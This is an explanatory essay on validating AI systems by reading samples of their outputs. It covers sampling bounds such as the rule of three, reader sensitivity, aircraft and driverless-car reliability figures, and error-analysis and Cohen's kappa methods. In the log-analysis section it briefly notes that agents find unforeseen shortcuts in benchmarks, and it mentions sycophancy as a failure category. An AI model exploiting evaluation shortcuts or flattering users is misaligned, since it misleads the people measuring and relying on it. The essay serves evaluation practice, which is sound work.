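# Validating learned systems when there are too many inputs and outputs to inspect by hand

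## What validating a learned system by inspection means

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, programs that read medical scans, and the language models behind chat assistants. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that it is fit for how people will use it. Very often, people do this by looking through examples of its inputs and outputs, which is called manual validation, or inspection.

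Suppose a customer-support assistant runs on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and handles one million conversations a month. Its team has read 300 of them and seen nothing wrong. Strictly, the team knows only that its readers noticed no fault in those 300. How far the 300 represent the 999,700 unread conversations depends on how the team picked them and on what its readers would have counted as a fault. The team could also miss a rare fault. If one conversation in a thousand goes badly, the month holds about a thousand bad ones, but a random 300 will more likely than not contain none of them.

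### Exploratory data analysis

The practice of looking at data before drawing conclusions from it comes from statistics. John Tukey argued for it in *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962). Statisticians at the time mostly studied inference, which is how to get from a sample to a claim about the population it came from. Tukey thought this was only part of the work. He held that someone entering a new area must "learn to ask first of the data what it suggests" and only later what it establishes, and that almost all explicit use of probability belongs to the later stage. A history in the data-visualisation magazine *Nightingale* dates exploratory data analysis from this paper. Tukey's textbook *Exploratory Data Analysis* followed in 1977.

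In his 1993 lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, Tukey thought most of the book's novelty had been in organising what working analysts already did: simple arithmetic, an emphasis on seeing results, no probability, and a willingness to notice things that might turn out to be chance. The central device was the equation data = fit + residual. An analyst describes the data with a simple pattern (the fit), subtracts it, looks for a further pattern in what remains (the residual), and repeats the process.

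The 1962 paper includes a table of 540 numbers, in 36 rows and 15 columns, whose ordinary scatter was about a quarter of a unit. Tukey wrote that one entry, near −16, was obvious from a brief scan. His arithmetical routine then marked that entry and seven others for rejection, and trimmed 29 less extreme ones. Looking worked here because the analyst could see the whole table and because each entry was a single number, so an extreme one stood out by its size. The statistician Peter Huber, in *Data Analysis*, describes the 1977 book as one for small data sets and pencil-and-paper methods.

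Tukey held that truly confirming a hypothesis requires data that the analyst collects after stating the question clearly. Anyone who looks long enough at a body of data will find some pattern by luck, and the same data cannot then be used to test that pattern. He wanted both exploratory and confirmatory analysis, often side by side. He had also warned in 1962 that the gap between what counts as an interesting indication and what counts as a conclusion widens as the structure of the data grows more complex, and conversations are highly complex data.

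By this standard, the support team's reading was exploratory. If the readers had found one wrong promise of a refund, that would have been enough to show that the fault exists. They noticed nothing, which is easily confused with the confirmatory claim that there is little to notice. To support that claim, the team would have to define the failure first and then draw fresh conversations.

### From plots to reading

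Methods for inspecting data carried over easily to learned systems. When a system predicts a number, such as a parcel's delivery time, the difference between the actual and predicted times is a residual in Tukey's sense, and an analyst can plot it against distance or day of the week. A post on a statistics blog, *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), argues that analysts look at the raw data but stop plotting once they have fitted a model, although a graph of the model together with the data would give them far better grounds for trusting it. For an image classifier, the equivalent is a page of the pictures it got wrong. A support conversation has no residual to plot, so the team reads full transcripts and tries a few prompts of its own.

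Many teams validate their systems by inspection. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began their evaluation with "vibe checks", and only three could explain clearly what they did in them. One participant, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same prompt for a series of fictional characters, judged whether each reply would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and entered a mark in a very large spreadsheet. The paper also cites an earlier study of teams at Microsoft in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

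*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Among those in production or pilot use, 74% depended primarily on human evaluation, and three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a score). Some of that human evaluation is stronger than reading a sample, because in many of these deployments an expert checks the agent's output before anyone relies on it. This check protects users from bad outputs but does not by itself measure how often they occur. Both studies gathered their data in 2025, partly through the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentages suggest a widespread habit but may not measure it accurately.

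Van der Maden and colleagues argue that the vibe check is a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and should be supported rather than replaced. This seems right as a defence of exploration. One of their participants used informal prompting to work out what to look for in the responses, then generated a larger, more structured set for users to rate. This is almost exactly Tukey's order of work. The defence does not justify shipping a system after informal prompting alone.

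### The terms, applied to the assistant

The input space is the set of all inputs a system can receive. For the assistant, an input is everything available to it when it replies: the customer's latest message, the earlier turns and perhaps an order record. The opening messages alone are too numerous to list in practice. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10^60 forms. If only one in 10^40 of these makes sense, 10^20 remain. At a million messages a month, the assistant would take over eight trillion years to receive them all. The output space is the set of everything the system can produce, which here includes actions such as issuing a refund.

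The usage distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Customers may ask about late parcels all day, but about the warranty on a discontinued kettle perhaps twice a year. *No free delivery service* (Nickel, 2024) separates the distribution that a developer cares about from the one that supplied the data, and argues that many modern domains are too large for anyone to collect test cases from the former in a controlled way. The support team is better placed than most because it can sample at random from logs of its own traffic. It loses that advantage if the 300 conversations all came from one quiet weekend, or from prompts that staff made up before launch.

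The usage distribution also changes over time. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a medical imaging system that developers train on data from a university hospital and then deploy in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Conditions that were rare in the training data become common, and the system makes more errors. A product recall could likewise make rare requests to the assistant common within a day and increase its errors.

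The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from the usage distribution leads to a failure. Write D(x) for the share of use that input x makes up, and q(x) for the probability that the assistant fails when it receives x. The second quantity is a probability because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the same message may get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. The failure rate is then

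p = Σ D(x) · q(x),

with the sum running over the whole input space. The expected number of failures a month is a million times p.

Inspection requires someone to have decided what counts as a failure. A specification is a statement of what the system must and must not do, e.g. "never promise a refund more than 30 days after delivery" or "never disclose one customer's details to another". "Be helpful" is also a specification, but it is hard to test against. An oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. For the refund rule, a supervisor who can see the policy and the order record can serve as the oracle. Many other requirements have no oracle that is easy to use.

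### Why the team cannot review the assistant as source code

With ordinary software, the team could also read the program. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) compares two functions. One computes tax deductions from income and expenses, and its description cites the part of the US tax code that determines the answer. The other takes an audio file and is described only as returning the spoken text. A programmer can write the first function from its description, and a colleague can check it. For the second, it is unclear when a result is correct, or even good enough, and developers use machine learning because they do not know how to write down the rule.

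By reading code, a reviewer can learn how a program treats cases that nobody will ever inspect. If a line of the tax function reduces the deduction above a certain income, a reviewer who understands that line knows what it does for every customer above that income. The assistant has no such line for refunds. How it handles them depends on a large number of numerical weights that training adjusted together, and the code that multiplies those weights is the same whether the assistant handles refunds well or badly.

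The National Academies reach a similar position from safety engineering. They say that the data specify a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples will get a response between theirs. This assumption can fail without any outward sign. They mention a classifier that told bears from dogs and had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. A person looking through its answers on typical photographs would have had little reason to suspect this. They add that methods of mathematical proof do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

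Kästner points out that ordinary software rarely has a complete, formal specification either, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable components. The support team can do the same. The code that pays refunds is presumably ordinary software, so a reviewer can read it and confirm that it refuses any payment above a set limit, whatever the language model outputs. The reviewer still cannot confirm in this way what the model's replies will promise customers.

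### Can it happen, how often, and can anyone rule it out?

Different colleagues will understand "We read 300 conversations and saw nothing wrong" as different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. If the worry is that the assistant discloses one customer's address to another, an engineer may take the sentence to mean that nobody has found a way to make this happen, a manager that it happens rarely, and a lawyer that it cannot happen.

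A failure can happen if q(x) is large enough to matter for at least one input x. One bad transcript is enough to show that the failure can happen, but clean transcripts are very weak evidence that it can't, because the input that causes it may be one that no customer has sent yet.

To estimate p, how often the fault occurs, the team needs a sample from the usage distribution and an oracle. If a tester tricks the assistant into disclosing an address after a week of trying, the team learns that the fault exists but almost nothing about how often it occurs with ordinary customers. A small p doesn't settle whether the fault is tolerable, because a rate of one in a million still means about one disclosed address a month.

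To rule the failure out, the team must show that q(x) is zero for every input in some stated set, including inputs that do not appear in its current traffic. When the set is practically unlimited, the team cannot show this by checking examples, but it can sometimes show it by argument. For example, if ordinary code stops the assistant from ever retrieving another customer's record, the assistant cannot pass on an address from that record.

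Researchers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft treat finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as distinct technical problems. The Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three tasks: finding any sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and failure probability before formal methods, which aim to provide guarantees. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that such guarantees may be unobtainable for a complex system.

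### Finding a failure and recognising one

Someone reading transcripts has to find a failure and recognize it. Finding it is usually much harder. Suppose a customer can make ten meaningfully different moves at each turn, and the assistant fails only after one particular sequence of six moves. There are a million possible sequences, but a supervisor who had the right transcript might need only three minutes to see the problem.

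Analysts exploring data faced the same difficulty. A standard way to look at a data set is to plot every variable against every other, which takes n(n−1)/2 scatterplots for n variables, or 36 for nine variables and 4,950 for a hundred. Wilkinson, Anand and Grossman (2005), in *Graph-Theoretic Scagnostics*, recount how John Tukey and Paul Tukey dealt with this in the 1980s. They had the computer describe each scatterplot by a few measures, such as the area its points covered and how far they departed from a straight line. The analyst then looked at the plots whose measures were unusual and judged what they showed.

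Tukey predicted in 1962 that graphs would increasingly become the means by which a person "supervises, and approves or disapproves" what the machine has already found. To those who feared that automation would discourage people from studying their data, he replied that most analysis is done by people with little time and limited training, who will study the data even less without tools.

Interviews with analysts partly support him. Demiralp, Haas and colleagues (2017) interviewed ten data scientists at IBM Research for *Foresight*, and seven said their main difficulty was not knowing where to start or how to explore the data effectively. The data scientists tended to follow whatever looked promising, and the researchers warn that this can keep an analyst in one part of the data while important things elsewhere go unseen. Ten people from one company are weak evidence, but a team that notices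 something odd about late parcels and spends the afternoon on them runs the same risk.

Recognizing a failure is only relatively easy, and sometimes it is hard. A participant in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted. Another participant, who worked on clinical reports, said that one wrong word could negate the whole report. A tired reader can easily overlook one word, and the support assistant's failures can be just as easy to overlook. If it grants a refund 45 days after delivery in a courteous, well-written reply, a reader who does not open the order record will pass the conversation, and a program that relies on that reader's judgment to search for failures will miss this one too.

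## How much a hand-checked sample can show

Customers could send the support assistant too many different opening messages to list, and other input spaces are larger still. A 256 by 256 colour image has 65,536 pixels, and each can take 16,777,216 colours (256 levels each of red, green and blue), so the number of possible images is 16,777,216^65,536, which has more than 473,000 digits. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible prompts of 50 tokens, which is only the length of a short paragraph. As with the customers' messages, only a tiny share of these prompts would make sense, but that share is still far too large to inspect.

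It is tempting to conclude that a few hundred examples can reveal nothing about a system with so many possible inputs. For average performance, this is wrong. Suppose the support team also marks whether each of its 300 conversations answered the customer's question, and 240 of them did. If the team picked the 300 at random, its estimate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300),

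or about 4.5 percentage points. The size of the input space does not appear in this formula. A random conversation has the same chance of being a bad one whether customers can write ten different messages or 10^250, so the number of bad ones in the sample depends only on that chance and on how many conversations the team reads. Even the length of the month hardly matters. With 10,000 conversations in the month instead of a million, the margin would still round to 4.5 points. To halve it, the team would have to read four times as many.

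This holds only if the sample is drawn at random from the usage distribution and the readers judge it correctly. A developer's test set often doesn't come from that distribution. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set can give too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. With a properly random sample, a team can measure average performance in a couple of days of reading, but rare failures are much harder to measure.

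### What a clean sample rules out

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random conversations are all free of failures is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, the chance that 300 conversations are all free of failures is 0.999^300, or about 74%.

The team can turn this around and ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

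p ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%. For a system that produces a million outputs a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a month.

If the true failure rate were above 1%, a team that read 300 random conversations would find them all clean less than one time in twenty. This doesn't show that the assistant probably fails 10,000 customers, since the true rate may be zero. It also doesn't show a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance depends partly on what the team had reason to believe beforehand. A team that wants to be wrong at most one time in a hundred must replace the 3 with 4.6, which gives a bound of 1.5%.

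A single failure among the 300 conversations raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, perhaps by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, they strictly need a new sample, because the 299 clean conversations came from the old version of the system.

The table applies the same arithmetic to lower rates, at three minutes a conversation.

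| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a month at that rate | Chance that 300 conversations contain none | Clean readings needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.7% | 300,000 | 15,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.97% | 3,000,000 | 150,000 hours |

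One full-time reader would need more than eight years to bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, and the assistant could still fail ten customers a month. To rule out even one disclosed address a month, the team would have to read three months' worth of conversations and find nothing wrong. With only a plain random sample, each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as much reading.

### When readers miss failures

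The rule of three assumes that readers recognise every failure in front of them. Let s be their sensitivity, the share of true failures that they flag. A reader then flags a random conversation with probability s × p, all n readings come back clean with probability (1 − sp)^n, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n).

If readers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles. The team's finding of no failures in 300 outputs is then consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, or 20,000 failures a month, and bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 would take 30,000 hours of reading. If readers catch only one in ten, which is conceivable when the failure is a single wrong word in a long output, the bound is about 10%.

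The team can't work out s from the clean readings alone. A reader might mark all 300 conversations as fine because they contain no failures, or because the reader missed them. The team has to measure sensitivity separately, for instance by slipping known failures in among the transcripts.

Sensitivity also differs from one kind of failure to another. Readers who never open the order records have zero sensitivity to late refunds, so the formula gives no bound on them, however many conversations they read. A second reader helps only if the two tend to miss different things, so one who also never opens the order records adds nothing on late refunds. If two readers each catch half of the failures and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three quarters, which lowers the bound to about 1.3%.

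### Small groups, combinations and new inputs

The 1% bound is also an average over all of the assistant's traffic. Suppose that 1% of customers write in Welsh. A random sample of 300 conversations will include about three in Welsh, with a 5% chance of including none. If all three are clean, the assistant could still be failing as many as 63% of its Welsh-speaking customers. The team can draw another 300 conversations from that group alone, which takes another 15 hours and, if all are clean, bounds the group's failure rate at about 1%. Doing this for twenty groups takes 300 hours. It works only for groups that someone has thought of and that a program can identify in the logs.

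Some failures occur only when several features of an input coincide. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer whenever an order was a gift, the buyer paid partly by voucher, and the parcel went abroad. If each of these is true of one order in twenty, independently of the others, all three coincide in one conversation in 8,000, which makes about 125 wrong answers a month. A sample of 300 has less than a 4% chance of including any of them. An analyst who looked at all the gift orders would find only one failure in 400, and would have little reason to suspect that gifts were part of the cause.

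Plotting the data does not solve this problem. An analyst who records 1,000 features of each conversation needs 499,500 plots to see every pair, which would take nearly 1,400 hours at ten seconds a plot. Even if no two features were related, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 25,000 of the pairs by chance. The wrong answers about gifts depend on a combination of three features, and there are more than 166 million such combinations.

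Finally, a bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from, and a product recall can change that distribution within a day. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns a certain product's safety, and the assistant answers every such request badly. If a recall raises these requests to a tenth of the traffic, the assistant will go from failing 1,000 customers a month to 100,000, without any change in its behaviour. Checking more answers from before the recall would have narrowed the bound on the old failure rate, but the team would have learned little about the new one.

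Learned systems may be especially exposed to this. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones. If so, failures will be concentrated in the inputs that a random sample contains least often. The Academies also describe a partial test, in which engineers hold back some unusual kinds of input during training and then see how well the system detects that they are unfamiliar. The result carries over only if these inputs are representative of the novelties the system will meet later, and nobody can check that before deployment.

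### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Safety engineers ran into the limits of sampling long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs such as those that control aircraft. They started from the probability of at least one failure in n inputs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is one minus the clean-sample formula. Their problem is so hard because the failure probability allowed for such software has historically been between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

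A system that just meets the strictest version, one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. Even after that wait, a test that ends at the first failure leaves a high risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

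Butler and Finelli also examined a way to learn more from each test. Programmers usually fix bugs as they find them, so the failure rate falls during testing, and a statistical model might predict how far further fixes will lower it. In one experiment they drew on, a program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. The calculation was optimistic because it assumed that the trend would continue far beyond the data.

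Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and decide the output by vote, so that an error in one version would do no harm. The combined system would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli replied that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, and that judgement is too weak a basis for assuming it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the two readers, who may make the same errors because both ignore the order records.

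Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly, because engineers can compress years of operation into a short time. Their example keeps the one-in-a-billion standard and allows a tenth of a second per test. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. They add that the tester must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program.

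The support assistant partly fits this exception. Engineers can run many thousands of test conversations with it at once, far faster than customers would start them. But if a person spends three minutes judging each one, the judging still takes the 15,000 hours shown in the table. For a system like this, the limit is how many outputs people can judge, and producing more outputs does not raise that limit.

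Butler and Finelli's conclusion applies to very low failure rates, and ordinary testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood likewise found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND applied this reasoning to a learned system, the driverless car. They treated each mile as a trial that a car either passes or fails. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet must drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The same calculation gives only 3.9 million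 miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because these are far more common.

A fleet with no deaths is the most favourable case. Once failures occur, the precision of the estimate depends on how many the tester has counted. With x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

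Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the 275 million miles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

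The distance is more than enough for the claim about injuries, by Kalra and Paddock's own formula. The miles needed are proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the true improvement as a fraction, so an 80% improvement takes 1/64 as many miles to detect as a 20% one. They had calculated that detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, so an 80% reduction should need only a few million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, had already put Waymo's rate of injury crashes 80% below the human rate.

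The number of human miles hardly affects the precision. Waymo held its own record fixed at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varied the number of human miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the confidence interval barely changes. The smaller of the two samples limits the precision, as the 300 conversations do for the support team.

Waymo's figures are the company's own, although it publishes the data behind them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, using Waymo's own mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, which gives a margin of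 about 25% by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so their percentages need not match, but in both, Waymo's crash rate was well below that of human drivers.

For serious injuries, Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, so the reduction is large, but the evidence does not support a figure as precise as "95%". Waymo also overstates its results in its announcement of 24 September 2026, where it calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injury. The 841 is an estimate of how many injury crashes did not happen, and it depends on a correction for crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo admits in its notes on method that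 it is hard to put a confidence interval on that correction. The estimate could be too high, so "at least" is unjustified.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically, and the rule of three supports this. Against a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of showing a lower rate, even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of Waymo's cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the top of that range, about 214 million miles without a death would be enough. Both figures cover the whole country's roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets, so neither is the right benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to 2024, but 50 million miles without one is still consistent with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million,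 several times the human average.

Results for small subgroups can also be unreliable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had only just started and the sample was small. Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The earlier figure was probably noise, although the two measures differ. Even 271.3 million miles are too few to settle some comparisons. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against 13 expected for human drivers, and that difference is not statistically significant.

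The miles also don't support claims about conditions in which the cars did not drive. The analysis leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that have already been mapped. Waymo also pools all of its software releases, since splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. The record shows that Waymo has usually released good software, but most of the miles are evidence about earlier versions rather than last week's release. To decide whether to put a release on the road, Waymo relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence. It presents the crash comparison as a check after deployment.

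Waymo could find the serious crashes in 271.3 million miles of driving without having anyone watch it all, because people notice serious crashes and the law requires a report. Even so, Teoh and colleagues had to read the accounts of several hundred incidents and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and they describe this method as unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. The support team is in a weaker position because when the assistant wrongly promises a refund, the conversation may be the only record of the mistake. Someone therefore has to read conversations just to find the ones that went wrong.

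## Reading a sample to decide what counts as failure

The support team cannot count failures until someone has decided what a failure is, and nobody will think of every kind in advance. The team can find kinds it had not thought to look for by reading even a few hundred conversations.

Automated checks depend on someone reading a sample first. A program can search a million conversations for late refund promises, but only after a person has noticed that the assistant makes them and has written down what counts as one. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls writing the scoring rules before looking at any data a common mistake.

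In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even the most rigorous evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They examined a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers under a written policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, asked language models whether each answer should have counted as correct, and then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine contradicted the policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Because the search started from tasks with very low scores, it was better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

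Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", among other faults. The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with less restrictive software around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in a study of 6,390 test transcripts, and urges other evaluators to review theirs.

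For *Zeno* (2023), researchers interviewed 18 people who build learned systems, including chatbots and health technology. All 18 worked to improve an aggregate score, and all also checked their models on real uses. One had found that a text-analysis model did worse on some kinds of text it had not been trained on, such as healthcare notes. Eleven made up their own inputs to probe for failures. Ten built test sets to measure how common a suspected failure was, and the other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did. Two were exploring automated ways to discover errors but still relied mainly on people. The interviews are evidence of what teams do and want, but not of how many failures they catch.

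Anthropic lists time, uneven coverage and reviewer fatigue as drawbacks of reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the procedure below but says it has "limited evidentiary support". The cases above show that reading can find serious faults, but not that it finds more per hour than other methods would.

### From transcripts to written rules

The procedure comes from qualitative social research. Husain and Shankar (2025) adapt it for language-model products in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. The support team could follow it like this.

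The team needs a random set of conversations to see how common each kind of failure is, and a varied set to cover cases that a random draw would mostly miss. For variety, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths, runs that ended suspiciously early, and extra examples of rare but critical subjects, such as mental health crises. Random sampling can still be the faster way to discover new categories. In the tests reported in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), it needed the fewest batches before new categories stopped appearing.

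Both sets should include conversations that went well. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several language models try to agree on an answer. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the failed debates and 35% of the successful ones, so someone who read only the failures might have mistaken these errors for the cause. Models persisted with a wrong framing in 60% of the failures but only 8% of the successes.

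The reader writes free-form notes describing in plain words whatever went wrong for the customer. For the 60 of 300 conversations in the earlier example that left the customer's question unanswered, the notes might read "asked for an order number the customer had already given" or "said the parcel had arrived when it was recorded as lost". Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in each transcript, since it may have caused later ones. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they recommend annotating at least 30 transcripts before letting an AI agent suggest problems, because its early guesses can bias the reader.

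**Grouping the notes into categories** usually takes several attempts. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. Two of them wrote short descriptions of a random 200 and grouped these. The team then merged, split and redefined the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 categories. Because the user's position differed, they separated incidents where nobody had a chance to stop the agent from those where someone tried and failed. The support team could similarly split a category whenever its members need different fixes. A language model can propose groupings, but someone must check them. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that files complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so the team never notices that users keep complaining about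 slow replies.

**Turn each category into a rule with borderline cases.** For late refunds, the rule might be:

- Count any reply that tells a customer a refund will be paid on an order delivered more than 30 days earlier.
- Count it even if no money was sent.
- Do not count an offer to ask a colleague about an exception.
- If the order record has no delivery date, mark the conversation as undecided.

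A rule for what counts as failure can later become the instructions for an automated grader. Rules for vaguer categories are harder to write. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, notes that people struggle to agree even on a definition of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a rule is clear, two people apply it to the same conversations without consulting each other. Suppose that they label 100 conversations:

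| | Reader B: failure | Reader B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: failure | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reader A: acceptable | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each reader passes 90% of conversations, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. The chance that both would flag the same conversation is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both would pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved:

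κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56,

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no more than chance, and negative for less. For three or more readers, Dubois and colleagues recommend related measures, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

A kappa of 0.56 is a reason to look at the eight disagreements, which show where the rule is unclear. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a pilot produced kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous borderline cases. The researchers rewrote their definitions and boundary rules, froze them, and then reached 0.61 to 0.79. Three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) needed five rounds to reach 0.85. A team should take its final measurement on conversations it did not discuss while revising the rule. Otherwise, kappa will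 partly reflect what the readers remember deciding.

Kappa is unstable when failures are rare. If two readers each flag two conversations in 100 and only one of those is the same, they agree on 98 conversations but kappa is 0.49. If they flag the same two, kappa is 1. To make kappa more stable, the readers should label a set that contains plenty of suspected failures. Readers can also agree on wrong labels. For example, two readers who both ignore the order records will miss the same late refunds.

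### When to stop reading

Husain and Shankar advise reading at least 100 transcripts and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing kinds. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. *Zeno*'s interviewers also stopped recruiting at saturation, when the last few interviews produced no new themes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* objects that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number.

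The team can get a better answer from its own notes with the Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose that the 60 failures fall into categories, six of which contain only one failure each. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about

6 / 60 = 10%.

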